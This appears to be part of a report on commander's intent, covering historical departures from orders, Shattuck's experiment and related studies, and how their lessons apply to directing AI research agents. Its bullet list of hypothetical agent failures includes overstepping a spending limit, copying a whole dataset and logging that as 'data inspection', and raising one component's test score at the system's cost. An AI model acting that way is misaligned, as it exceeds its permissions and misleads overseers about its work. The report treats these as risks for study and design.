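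The order of 23 June, printed in *Series I Volume XXVII-III Serial 45* of the war's official records, is much harder to follow. Lee wrote that if Hooker's army "remains inactive", Stuart could leave two brigades to watch it and withdraw with the other three. But if Hooker did not appear to be moving north, Stuart had better come back west of the mountains and cross the river there. An inactive army is also not moving north, so both instructions applied to the same situation. The day before, Lee had made the move depend on Hooker marching, but this order seemed to require Hooker's army to stand still. Lee then left Stuart to judge whether he could "pass around their army, without hinderance", doing all the damage he could on the way. Whichever way he crossed the river, Stuart "must move on and feel the right of Ewell's troops".

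Stuart therefore knew where he was supposed to end up and why. He also had advice that favoured the longer route. James Longstreet, the corps commander who passed on Lee's first letter, added a note, which is in the same volume. He argued that crossing behind the Confederate army would reveal its plans, and that Stuart should not leave unless he could go round the enemy's rear. John Mosby, who led a band of irregular cavalry, recommended the road through the village of Haymarket, according to HMDB's *Haymarket During the War*. Stuart also had a personal reason to want a success. Union cavalry had surprised him at Brandy Station on 9 June, and the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *The Gettysburg Campaign* (2013) says the Richmond newspapers demanded that he redeem himself.

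Stuart set out early on 25 June with about 5,000 men. At Haymarket he found the road full of Union infantry marching north, and instead of turning back he swung further east to get around them. *The Effect of Personality of Senior Leaders* (Landrith, 1997) puts him more than 45 miles from the nearest part of Ewell's corps at that point. He crossed the Potomac less than 20 miles from Washington, cut telegraph lines, damaged a canal and captured 125 wagons at Rockville, according to HistoryNet. The Union army was now marching between him and Lee. On 1 July he reached Dover, Pennsylvania, and could not find any Confederate troops. He wrote in the *Official Report of Maj. General James E. B. Stuart* that the whereabouts of his own army was "still a mystery" that evening.

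Lee discovered the problem because he heard nothing from Stuart. On 28 June one of Longstreet's scouts told Lee that the Union army was already north of the Potomac, as Lee had feared six days earlier. On 1 July, after the battle of Gettysburg had begun, a message from one of Stuart's officers got through and Lee learned where Stuart was. Stuart arrived on the afternoon of 2 July.

With Stuart absent, Lee had to pull his army together without knowing what was in front of it. Henry Heth, whose division opened the battle, admitted that he was "ignorant what force was at or near Gettysburg". Nicastro points out in *Why Gettysburg?* that the ride also left Lee without his cavalry screen. While Stuart held the passes, Hooker's superiors in Washington complained that they could not find out where Lee was. The day after Stuart left, an intelligence officer reported to Hooker that Lee's entire army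 was heading for the Potomac.

Historians still dispute how far this explains the Confederate defeat. Lee had kept two of Stuart's brigades and had other cavalry, and Lartigue argues in *Shared Blame (Inertial Leadership, Indiscipline, and Horse Blinders)* that these units failed too. Lee's decisions to attack a strong position on 2 and 3 July, after Stuart had returned, did at least as much to lose the battle.

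### Kluck's crossing of the Marne, 1914

Germany began the First World War by sending its strongest armies through Belgium to get around the French from the north. Alexander von Kluck's First Army was on the outer edge of the turn, with Karl von Bülow's Second Army on its left. Helmuth von Moltke, nephew of the Prussian Moltke and now head of the German army, tried to direct them by wireless from Luxembourg.

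During the night of 2 September, Moltke sent a message that *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914* quotes in full. It began by stating "the intention", which was to push the French away from Paris towards the south-east. Kluck's army was to follow "in echelon" behind the Second, staggered back to one side, and protect the flank of all the armies.

Kluck knew, as Moltke apparently did not, that his army was level with Bülow's or ahead of it. To obey, he would have had to halt until Bülow passed him, while the retreating French, perhaps a day's march in front, got away. But he wrongly believed that he had knocked the British out of the war and that the French troops on his right were scattered survivors. According to History of War's *First Battle of the Marne, 5-10 September 1914 (France)*, the British force was intact, and those French troops belonged to a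 new army assembling around Paris.

Kluck also believed that the Supreme Command had accepted his last unauthorised turn, and his memoir cites the September message as evidence. Moltke's directions of 28 August had sent him west of the river Oise, but on the 31st he turned inwards across it. World History Encyclopedia's *First Battle of the Marne* also describes him turning without consulting Moltke, who agreed afterwards, but EBSCO's article of the same title attributes the change of direction to Moltke.

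Kluck pressed on and crossed the Marne, leaving only one corps between his army and Paris. On the afternoon of 3 September, according to Magistoria's *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), Allied airmen reported four German corps turning south-east. Joseph Gallieni, who commanded the defence of Paris, at once began preparing an attack on Kluck's exposed flank. Moltke, Kluck's superior, did not learn until 4 September that Kluck had crossed the river. He ordered the First and Second Armies to halt and face Paris, but too late to prevent the attack.

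On 5 September Kluck's lone corps ran into the new French army coming out of the city. He pulled the rest of his troops back over the Marne to meet it, which opened a wide gap between him and Bülow. British and French troops advanced into the gap, and on 9 September the Germans began to retreat. They had lost their chance of a quick victory in the west and now faced a long war on two fronts. Weapons and Warfare reports that some German historians think Germany lost the war that month.

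Moltke shared the blame with Kluck for keeping 331,000 men on his own left wing, far from the decisive point. According to Magistoria, a school of German officers and writers instead blamed Richard Hentsch, the staff officer who delivered the order to retreat.

### Rommel's first offensive in Cyrenaica, 1941

Erwin Rommel landed in Libya in February 1941 with a small German force. The British had just driven Germany's Italian allies out of Cyrenaica, the eastern part of the country, and he was there to stop the British from going further.

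Rommel's instructions were to defend. He answered to both the Italian commander in Libya, Italo Gariboldi, and the army high command in Germany. Gariboldi intended the operation at Marsa el Brega, a narrow passage between the sea and rough country, as a reconnaissance to test British strength, and told Rommel not to attack there without his approval. The high command also urged caution, and did not expect the Germans and Italians to be strong enough to reach Agedabia before May, according to Weapons and Warfare.

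Rommel could see that the British were weak, partly because they had sent much of their force to Greece. His own high command was so cautious because Hitler meant to invade the Soviet Union that summer, and the generals planning the invasion wanted to commit as little as possible to Africa. Rommel probably did not know this, since as far as historians can tell, nobody had told him.

Rommel took El Agheila on 24 March and Marsa el Brega on 31 March. He had Agedabia by 1 April, according to German War Machine (2015), a month or more earlier than the high command thought possible. Then he sent columns across Cyrenaica in three directions, flying above them in a light aircraft to hurry them along. His troops pushed the British back to the Egyptian border but failed to take the port of Tobruk.

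Rommel's superiors quickly heard what he had done, because the news was good and he had no reason to hide it. A letter from Rommel's staff, quoted in WW2 Today's *At Rommel's Side*, describes Hitler as "very happy" about El Agheila and Mussolini as surprised. The high command was much less pleased by what followed, and in late April its chief of staff, Franz Halder, sent General Friedrich Paulus to Africa to find out what Rommel was doing and restrain him.

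Rommel's departure from his superiors' intent left him besieging Tobruk at the end of a supply line well over 1,000 kilometres long. His repeated attacks on the port failed. A British offensive relieved it late in 1941, and by early January 1942 he was back around El Agheila, where he had started.

In 1942 Rommel attacked again and did take Tobruk. The plan was to clear Cyrenaica, send only light forces into Egypt, and then release aircraft for an assault on Malta, the island from which the British attacked his supply ships. According to the New Zealand war history on NZETC, the German naval staff in Rome objected to a deep advance because of the supply problem, but Rommel's confidence prevailed. This time he had permission, but the advance ended in defeat at El Alamein.

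### Sharon at the Mitla Pass, 1956

In October 1956 Israel secretly agreed with Britain and France to attack Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal that summer. An Israeli attack near the canal would give Britain and France an excuse to intervene. On 29 October Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, had 395 paratroopers dropped east of the Mitla Pass. That evening he announced that Israeli forces had taken positions close to the canal. The secret plan required little more of the paratroopers. Their brigade commander, Ariel Sharon, drove across the desert with the rest of the brigade to join them.

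Sharon radioed for permission to take the pass. According to Weapons and Warfare, the General Staff answered, "Don't advance, stay where you are", and repeated the order early the next morning. At 11:00 Rehavam Ze'evi, chief of staff of the Southern Command, arrived in a light aircraft. Sharon asked again, and Ze'evi allowed him only to send in a patrol, which was to avoid serious fighting.

Sharon did not know about the excuse. He knew his brigade was deep in Egyptian territory and believed enemy forces were about to attack its flanks. But the Israeli air force controlled the sky, so Egyptian tanks were less dangerous than he thought. The British had also delayed bombing Egypt's airfields, so Israel's leaders were waiting nervously for their partners to begin and had little reason to want a bigger battle.

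He sent in about 200 men under Major Motti Gur. Decades later, a veteran named Dan told the Jerusalem Post that the Egyptians had pulled back to make the pass look empty. They opened fire from both sides once the column was inside, and the paratroopers had to fight their way up the slopes to win.

The General Staff knew that Sharon was sending a patrol, but it could not learn that he had started a battle until after the shooting began. In his diary of the campaign, Dayan complained that the paratroopers had called the advance a patrol to satisfy headquarters. He would have preferred them to defy him openly.

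The Jerusalem Post's *Paratroopers* gives the Israeli loss as 38 killed and 120 wounded, and Wikiwand's *Operation Kadesh* puts the Egyptian dead at 260. EBSCO's *Battle of Sinai* counts 189 Israeli dead in the whole campaign, so about a fifth of them died in a pass that Israel did not need to take to meet its agreement with Britain and France.

### Five causes, and what better wording could have done

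How the orders were written matters most in Stuart's case, because people who have studied them for years still disagree about whether he broke them. Eric Wittenberg, co-author of a book about the ride, maintains in a forum thread titled *on lee stuart orders and gettysburg* that Stuart obeyed them "to the letter", and mentions that the historian Jeff Wert disagrees. According to the publisher's description on AbeBooks, Warren Robinson thinks Stuart may not have disobeyed Lee but did abuse the discretion Lee gave him. Landrith thinks Stuart kept to the wording but lost sight of the intent when he turned east at Haymarket.

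When an order is an *ambiguous statement* like this, the subordinate's temperament determines how he interprets what it leaves open. Lee gave discretionary orders to other generals as well, with quite different results. In May 1863 D. H. Hill declined to act on his and asked for definite orders. On the first evening at Gettysburg, Lee told Ewell to attack the high ground south of the town "if practicable", and Ewell, who was unused to such orders, decided against it. Stuart used the discretion in his orders to ride to the outskirts of Washington.

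Clearer wording would probably have prevented most of the harm. Lee had explained the purpose well enough, but he hadn't ranked reaching Ewell above damaging the enemy, given a date, or described what counted as a hindrance. Had he written "be with Ewell by the 28th, and turn back if a Union column blocks your road", Stuart would have known to turn back at Haymarket. Lee could have written that without a modern format for orders, so Landrith's warning against faulting him for not using one doesn't answer this criticism. Landrith's other argument, a contrast with John Buford, the Union cavalry general who found Lee's army and reported it precisely, is less convincing because Landrith credits Buford's success both to very specific orders and to his good use of wide discretion.

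Kluck had to work from an out-of-date intent. Moltke's message described a formation that no longer existed, so Kluck couldn't carry it out as written without stopping for a day or more. Clearer wording would not have helped, because Moltke did not know where his armies were. Kluck did know, and the 1933 manual would later require an officer in his position to report at once that he was changing his mission. If Kluck had sent a message to Luxembourg on the morning of 3 September, Moltke's order to face Paris might have come a day sooner.

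The outdated order meant Kluck had to depart from some part of it, but he chose which part to drop. He kept the pursuit, where his own army might win a great victory, and neglected the flank, which mattered to all the armies. This is *a local aim put in place of the general one*. Moltke's wording made it easier, because he had called the pursuit "the intention" and listed the flank among the First Army's tasks. An officer trained to put purpose above task could feel justified in pursuing. But protecting the flank was a limit on the pursuit, since no advance was worth having if the French could attack it from behind. If Moltke had written that the flank came first even if the French escaped, Kluck would have had no respectable argument for pursuing, though he might still have done so.

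Rommel's orders set a clear limit, and he went past it. The simplest explanation is ambition, helped by his skill at spotting a weak enemy. Telling him about the planned invasion of the Soviet Union might have given him a reason to hold back, but in 1942 he knew about the plan to invade Malta and still argued for advancing. Ambition is hard to prove, because an officer who wants glory acts the same way as one who sees an opening. Landrith calls Stuart's ride self-serving, but the evidence is Stuart's love of display and hostile newspaper coverage, not anything Stuart wrote about his motives.

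Sharon stretched the permission he was given. Ze'evi agreed to a patrol that would avoid serious fighting, and Sharon sent a column big enough to fight a battle. Guderian had done much the same with his "reconnaissance in force" in France. Tighter terms, such as allowing thirty men to go as far as the entrance and return at the first shot, would have kept Sharon's column of 200 out of the pass or forced him to disobey openly. Dayan seems to have wanted at least that much openness. Knowing the purpose would have removed one of Sharon's reasons for taking the pass, though not his fear for his brigade, and the secret agreement made it difficult to tell him anyway.

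Rommel and Sharon were both given limits without the reasons for them, because the reasons were secret. A commander who sees a weak enemy or an empty pass, and knows no reason to leave it alone, easily concludes that his superiors are being timid. A superior who can't explain a limit can still tell him that there is an important reason for it which has to stay secret.

### Outcome bias

Hermann von François is the usual example of a German general whose disobedience succeeded. In August 1914 he commanded a corps in East Prussia, which two Russian armies were invading. His superior, Max von Prittwitz, wanted to meet the Russians near Gumbinnen. François advanced towards the border instead and attacked them at Stallupönen on 17 August. When ordered to break off, he replied that he would do so once he had beaten the Russians. He took about 3,000 prisoners and then withdrew.

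Three days later François pressed for an attack at Gumbinnen, and Prittwitz agreed. François's own corps did well, but the one beside it broke, and Prittwitz was so alarmed that he proposed giving up East Prussia. The high command dismissed him and sent Hindenburg and Ludendorff. On 28 August, during the battle of Tannenberg, Ludendorff ordered François to turn north and help another corps. François kept going east, across the Russian Second Army's line of retreat. The Germans took some 90,000 prisoners, and historians have admired François's judgement.

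François was equally headstrong on all three occasions. He had a good case at Tannenberg, since the Russians in front of him were collapsing and cutting them off was the purpose of the battle. His only argument at Stallupönen was that he was winning a fight his commander had not wanted. He was also lucky at Tannenberg, because the other Russian army, which could have come to the rescue, hardly moved. If it had marched south in time, his thin line might have been caught between two armies, and instructors would now teach his decision as a mistake.

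*Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. They described medical decisions to students, such as whether to operate on a heart patient, and gave them the odds. The students rated the same decision better when the patient survived than when the patient died, even though they knew everything the doctor had known.

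This bias can lead a superior to encourage departures that lose time overall. Suppose a certain kind of departure gains a day in eight cases out of ten and loses ten days in the other two, so that ten of them lose twelve days on balance. A superior who judges each by its result will praise eight officers and punish two, and most of his staff will conclude that such departures are a good idea.

In all four cases, the superior's reaction matched how the campaign was going. Moltke let Kluck's turn at the Oise stand, and a few days later Kluck went further. Hitler was delighted with Rommel's success at El Agheila, and by the summer of 1942 Rommel could talk his superiors out of their own plan. The 1941 campaign gave him the nickname "Desert Fox", according to Imperial War Museums' *How Rommel became the Desert Fox* (2024), although the British held Tobruk against him. Lee, who had lost a battle,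 rebuked Stuart. In one account that Landrith repeats, he told Stuart he had not heard a word from him for days.

Dayan was more consistent than most. He thought Sharon was right to attack without orders but criticised him for attacking head-on, which got soldiers killed unnecessarily. In his diary he wrote that he minded less when a unit did more than he had asked than when it failed in its task. There is a reasonable argument for this, since an army that punishes every excess will soon have officers who never go beyond their orders, and Israel in 1956 depended on speed. But it meant accepting in advance that some of his soldiers would die for objectives he didn't want. Przybyło (2019), in *Gdzie tu można zabijać Arabów?*, a Polish article on Sharon's early career, notes that opinions of him range from adoration to hatred, and people's view of Mitla tends to follow their view of the man.

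It is fairer to judge these commanders by what they knew or should have known when they decided than by what happened next. At Haymarket, Stuart could see that his road was blocked, and Lee had made the ride conditional on free passage. Kluck had not found out who was on his right, though he was responsible for that flank. Sharon had asked for permission to take the pass and been refused each time. By this test all three chose badly. Rommel judged the enemy in front of him correctly, but his judgment of supplies was worse, since he had every reason to know how far he was from Tripoli.

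These cases show how departures from orders can fail, but not how often they do, because nobody has counted all the departures in any war. Historians write about the ones that helped to decide a famous campaign. A captain who harmlessly ignored a foolish order would leave little trace in the records, as would one whose minor disobedience got a few men killed on an unimportant day.

### The same causes in an AI research programme

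All five causes have counterparts in work that a research director might hand to AI research agents.

- **An ambiguous statement.** The director asks an agent to find out why training runs are slow and to fix the problem "if practical". The agent rewrites a program that four other teams rely on, and its reading of the words is defensible.
- **An intent out of date.** An agent is comparing two training methods when the team decides to abandon one of them. Nobody tells the agent, and it spends the rest of the week's computing time on the abandoned method.
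- **A local aim in place of the general one.** An agent responsible for one component raises that component's test score by using memory the rest of the system needs, so the whole system gets worse.
- **Ambition.** Nobody knows whether an agent can want glory, but training that rewards impressive results could have a similar effect. The agent goes past its spending limit because stopping there would leave it without a finding to report.
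- **Permission stretched.** The director lets an agent take a quick look at another group's dataset. The agent copies the whole set, trains a model on it, and records all this in its log as "data inspection".

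## How accurately subordinates understand intent

Lawrence Shattuck, an American army officer, tried in the 1990s to measure how often subordinates misread a superior's intent. He asked battalion commanders what their subordinates should do when events no longer fitted the plan, then asked the subordinates what they would do. The answers matched about half the time by a loose standard and a third of the time by a strict one.

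### Shattuck's experiment

Shattuck worked with David Woods of Ohio State University, who studied how people run complex systems such as nuclear power plants. Woods and two colleagues had earlier studied technicians who used an expert system, a program that gave them step-by-step instructions. The technicians had to depart from those instructions in 78% of cases to solve the problem correctly. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes an experiment on what army officers do in similar situations.

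Four active-duty US battalions took part, each with its commander and four company commanders. The battalion commanders knew the subject was intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

1. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent.
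2. The company commanders had another week to write their own orders, which they then briefed back to the battalion commander.
3. An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies from carrying out their task, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. In both, the intent statement contained enough to guide them.
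4. The battalion commander told the investigator how each company commander ought to respond.
5. The company commanders read the reports and reasoned aloud on video until they reached a decision.
6. The battalion commander watched the videos and judged whether each decision matched.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53%. Shattuck then removed six. In three, the company commander had stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because he had misread the report. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but he accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. That left 11 accepted decisions out of 32, or 34%.

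The company commanders who matched began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's procedures and intent statement, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. Most of those who failed never mentioned the intent statement. One decided to move his company even though the enemy would have struck its flank before it finished moving. A few would not act until they had more information. Others ignored facts about enemy units in the report, or kept to their assigned task while nearby events threatened the battalion's larger aim. Sometimes the two commanders meant different things by a standard term such as "delay".

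Not all of these are failures to understand intent. The officer who misjudged how long his move would take may have known exactly what his commander wanted. Reading the statement also may not be why the successful officers succeeded, since abler officers may be more likely to read it.

Some of the intent statements were poor guides anyway. Their method sections often prescribed a path for each unit, which doesn't help once that path is blocked. In another exercise Shattuck describes, a brigade commander was proud of an intent statement that was mostly instructions to particular units. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify it, he replied with some irritation that if the battalion got its job wrong, another task force wouldn't get through. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably the better intent statement.

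### How much weight the 34% can bear

With only 32 decisions, the estimates are imprecise. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 20% to 52% for 11 of 32 and 36% to 69% for 17 of 32. But each company commander made two decisions, and each battalion commander wrote one order and judged eight decisions, so one badly written statement could have led to errors in all eight. If decisions within a battalion had a correlation of just 0.1, the 32 would contain about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the interval for the strict count of 11 would widen to roughly 17% to 57%.

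Shattuck saw no sign that company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commanders matched more often, though their service ranged from a week to 21 months. This surprised many people who believe in getting to know one's subordinates, but with sixteen officers, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, has a more basic objection. The battalion commanders compared each decision with the one they would have made. *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (Stewart, 2009) distinguishes armies that treat intent as a route to one expected solution from armies that treat it as a boundary within which any solution will do. Under mission command, a captain who serves the purpose in a way the colonel hadn't thought of has done well, but the same decision is a failure in Shattuck's strict count.

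The three loose matches look like such cases. Counting them as successes, but not the three lucky ones, gives 14 of 32, or 44%. Some of the 15 decisions the battalion commanders rejected may also have been within the intent, but nobody asked the commanders about this. So 34% probably understates how often the company commanders would have served the intent. On the other hand, the company commanders had a week to study the order, had given a backbrief, and were not under fire.

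The experiment also had no group working without an intent statement. Officers who share a doctrine might agree a third of the time anyway, so the results can't show how much the statement helped.

### Later studies of soldiers

Later researchers mostly used quicker tests. Stewart reviewed eight studies for a chapter in Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). In one, from an Australian army experiment in 2000, Peter Murphy gave a brigade commander's team one-sentence descriptions of situations and asked everyone to rank four responses by how well they suited the commander's intent. The sample was too small for formal analysis, but in one situation three subordinates agreed closely with each other and not with their superior. A director who polls several agents and finds that they agree has learned little about whether they are right.

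Andrew Leggatt tested more than 100 people in a headquarters spread over several countries. Each day for four days, the exercise commander chose six statements about the operation, and everyone marked them true or false in light of the commander's intent. Participants from countries where English wasn't the main language scored lower but were just as confident as the others. Teams closer to the commander in the organisation did better because they more often identified the false statements, which showed that they knew what the commander did not want. All the teams recognised what the commander wanted about equally well.

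Stewart suggests that commanders mostly write down what they want, so a reader has to infer the rest from knowing them. Antigoals, Klein's term for the outcomes a commander wants to avoid, were the least common ingredient in the American intent statements he studied. Directors could leave agents less to infer by writing antigoals down.

Better communication tools don't necessarily help subordinates understand intent. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, tested understanding with true-or-false statements in an American and Singaporean exercise in October 2006. One group had basic email, text chat and shared files, and the other also had video conferencing, shared maps and documents that several people could edit at once. The better-equipped group did significantly worse, according to Stewart. But two thirds of the basic group had served in peace operations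 like the one in the exercise, compared with about a fifth of those in the other group who answered the question, so experience could account for the whole difference.

The wording of the statement seems to matter. *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) compared how leaders and their subordinates ranked courses of action in a simulated police task. When the mission changed unexpectedly, they agreed more if the intent statement gave the values for setting priorities than if it gave the leader's preferred actions. This supports what Shattuck suspected about method sections. *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams* (Hayne, Troup and Li) also found that changing the wording of an intent statement changed how well a team worked together in a game, though teamwork is only an indirect sign of understanding.

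Talking through examples may help more than better wording. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, distinguish *explicit intent*, the words of the statement, from *implicit intent*, the expectations and constraints that the commander leaves unsaid. They designed a pocket card that prompts a company commander to invent a situation, ask the platoon leaders "what if" questions, listen to their reasons as well as their answers, and explain where his own thinking differs.

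In one study, 166 soldiers in 49 teams answered a questionnaire before and after 45 to 75 minutes of discussion. Subordinates' answers matched their leader's significantly more closely after the discussion, and 70% of participants reported learning something about the leader's intent. The study had no comparison group, so some of the effect might have come from answering the same questions twice, or from an hour's friendly conversation about anything. The questionnaire measured agreement rather than decisions. Still, it is encouraging that an hour made any difference, since many of the leaders were strangers whom the experimenters had picked at random.

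### AI agents with incomplete instructions

Experiments on AI agents have mostly studied the narrower question of what an agent does when its instructions leave something out. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems from GitHub, with details removed from the problem reports. A simulated user has the full reports and will answer the agents' questions.

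The agents generally went ahead without asking questions unless their instructions encouraged them to ask. Even then, they struggled to tell incomplete reports from complete ones. When they did ask about incomplete reports, they solved more problems than agents that couldn't ask. The largest relative gain for any model was 74%.

These models date from early 2025, and programming agents have improved a great deal since. Frontier models had also seen some of the test's problems in training, according to an OpenAI audit that Epoch AI reported in September 2026 on its SWE-bench Verified page. A model that remembers the original report can fill in the missing details without asking, which would make guessing look safer than it is.

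Asking more often isn't enough, because the questions can be bad. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to ask generic, safe questions that bring in little information, unless their training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies agents that can question a simulated user once before they start programming. In that setting, a question is useful only if the user can answer it and the answer affects whether the task succeeds. Someone who reports a crash knows which button they pressed but probably not which file contains the fault. In that study, extra questions wasted the user's effort, and the irrelevant answers cancelled out any gain from the useful ones.

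Agents also have trouble abandoning a first guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Philippe Laban and colleagues, describes more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models tended to attempt a full answer early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on those assumptions after the missing facts arrived. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they did nearly as well as with the original instructions.

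Agents seem to make the opposite error from Shattuck's cautious officers, who wouldn't act without more information. Woods and his colleagues described both errors in nuclear power plant operators. Some operators kept following the rules when circumstances had changed, and others adapted without the knowledge they needed to do it well. The agents in these experiments mostly made the second error.

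None of these experiments gave an agent a purpose and then confronted it with an event that broke the plan, so none produced a figure comparable with Shattuck's. A user knows the missing detail and can supply it, but when an experiment gives an unexpected result, the director may not have an answer ready, and the agent has to work out what the purpose implies.

### How accurate a reading has to be

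Whether 34% or 53% is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that a right act is worth 1, that waiting is worth 0, and that a wrong act costs *h*. If the subordinate reads the intent correctly with probability *p*, acting on that reading is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*h*.

Acting is better than waiting when this is above zero, that is, when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *h*. The table shows how harmful a mistake can be before acting stops being better than waiting.

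| Chance of a correct reading | Acting beats waiting if a wrong act costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Company commanders who are right 34% of the time should act only if a mistake would do at most about half as much harm as a success would do good. At 53%, a mistake could do slightly more harm than a success would do good. The 53% figure is the better of Shattuck's two for this calculation, because a battalion benefits from a right decision even if the captain made it by luck.

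If *h* is 100, the required accuracy is 100/101, or just over 99%. A leak of confidential work could easily do a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary piece of research does good. To be 95% confident that an agent is that accurate, a director would need to see it read the intent correctly about 300 times in a row. Until an agent has passed such a test, a flat limit is the better instruction for acts that could do this much harm.

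The formula assumes that waiting does no harm. If it does, the subordinate can take more risk. When delay loses as much as a right act would gain, an agent that is right nine times in ten should act as long as a mistake would lose less than 19 times that amount, rather than 9 times.

An agent can usually ask instead of waiting. If a successful act gains 1 and a mistake loses *h*, a question that raises the agent's accuracy from *p* to *q* is worth asking when (*q* − *p*)(1 + *h*) is more than the value lost by asking. Suppose an answer from the director would raise accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99. If a mistake loses 10, the question is worth almost as much as a successful act. If a mistake loses 0.1, the question is worth about 0.1, and the director would probably rather not be asked.

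An agent's average accuracy also doesn't show where its mistakes fall. An agent facing 100 decisions might be right 99% of the time on the 80 where the intent is clear and 54% of the time on the other 20, for an average of 90%. If a correct decision earns 1 point and a mistake loses 5, acting on all 100 earns 40 points, while acting only on the clear ones and waiting on the rest earns about 75. The agent can get the higher score only if it knows which decisions are unclear. The agents in *Ambig-SWE* found this difficult, so an agent that notices its own doubt could be worth more to a director than one with a slightly better average.

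### Intent two levels up, and errors that multiply

In an army, a purpose has to pass through many layers of command. In principle the intents nest, so that each commander's purpose is part of the one above, as the captain's defence of the bridge served the division's aim of protecting a town. British and American doctrine both expect officers to know the intent two levels up.

Commanders often leave out higher-level goals. Only eight of the 35 American intent statements that Klein studied gave any, while more than a third of the content was about the plan. Klein thought this might be because the exercises had no division or corps in play. Stewart's explanation is that soldiers with little freedom over their method have little need of the wider context. He also cites a survey by A. D. Firth that asked 30 British and 30 American officers whether the task, the purpose or the higher commander's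 intent mattered most to them. More than 80% of the British officers chose the intent, compared with 40% of the Americans.

If each layer knows only what the layer above told it, misunderstandings accumulate. Suppose a research director instructs a lead agent, which instructs three others, each of which starts agents of its own. If every agent understands its instructions 90% of the time and passes on its own version, the chance that the director's meaning reaches any given agent at the bottom intact is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. At 53% per layer, the chance would be about 15%.

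This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. The first assumption may not hold for copies of one model, because they tend to share misreadings. If one copy understands the phrase, the others probably will too, so the chance that all of them understand it may be closer to 90% than 73%. But they would then share any misreading too, and no agent would be in a position to notice it.

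The obvious remedy is to give every layer the director's original statement along with its own instructions. Each agent then reads the purpose directly, with one chance of misreading it instead of three. This works best when the statement is short, current, and understandable to an agent doing a small part of the job. It won't help if the statement is ambiguous.

Restating the intent also doesn't fix a bad division of the work unless the lower agent compares its task with the purpose and reports any conflict. An agent at the bottom may understand the purpose perfectly and still have the wrong task, because the agent above misread the purpose when it assigned the task. Suppose each layer makes an error 10% of the time, and agents catch 60% of the errors made by the layer above. Each of the first two layers then passes on an uncorrected error only 4% of the time, and the chance of success after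 three layers rises from 73% to about 83%. Errors in the last layer remain, since no agent below can catch them.

Anthropic ran into these problems when it built a research tool in which a lead agent splits up a question and gives the parts to other agents, according to its June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system*. At first the lead agent gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One agent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each of the others an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also let agents save some results directly to files, so that they wouldn't lose information by relaying it through the lead agent.

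That is one company's account of its own product. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) covers several popular multi-agent systems and sorts their failures into fourteen types. Roughly two fifths of the failures came from how the systems were set up, including agents that disregarded their task specification. About a third arose between agents, for example because one withheld information or didn't ask another to clarify. The rest involved poor checking or stopping at the wrong time. The paper doesn't measure errors per layer, so its figures can't replace the assumed 90%.

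*Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent* (Whitworth and Hone, 2007) proposes a method for armies that a director of AI agents could use to measure how much intent is lost. A brigade commander reads the orders that officers two and three levels down have written and marks, on a line from "minimally" to "totally", how well each conveys the original intent. The commander then rates the same orders on details such as urgency, timing and boundaries. The method still needed a trial in a real command when the paper was presented. With AI agents, the director would need to do little more than save the messages that agents send each other and read a sample of those from the lowest layer.

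### Running Shattuck's experiment on AI agents

Shattuck could ask each captain about a situation only once, because the captain would already have thought about it the second time. A research director can copy an agent at a given moment in its work and put the same situation to fifty copies that have no information about one another. This allows a better version of the experiment that uses far fewer resources than two weeks of a battalion's time.

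The truthfulness project from earlier in the report can serve as an example. The director writes the purpose, key tasks, end state and limits, and the agent plans its work. Someone other than the director then invents events that the plan doesn't cover. In one, the copy of the model saved before preference training is damaged, so the planned comparison is impossible. In another, the first experiment answers the main question on the second day, with most of the computing time unused. A few events should tempt the agent to break a limit. For example, the reserved test questions could be in a folder it has to open.

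Before seeing any responses, the director writes down what the agent should do and which other responses would be acceptable. This answers Stewart's objection, because an unexpected response that serves the purpose counts as correct. The copies should act in a sealed-off duplicate of the project rather than describe what they would do, since an agent's description may not match its behaviour. The director then judges the results without knowing which version of the instructions each copy received.

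Some copies should get only the order, without the purpose. Comparing their results with those of the other copies would show how much the intent statement contributes, which Shattuck's design couldn't do. Other copies could get a statement with antigoals added, or with the company's purpose as well as the team's. Reliably distinguishing a 34% success rate from a 53% one takes about 100 independent decisions in each group. Agents could produce that many in an afternoon, far more than an army could easily arrange.

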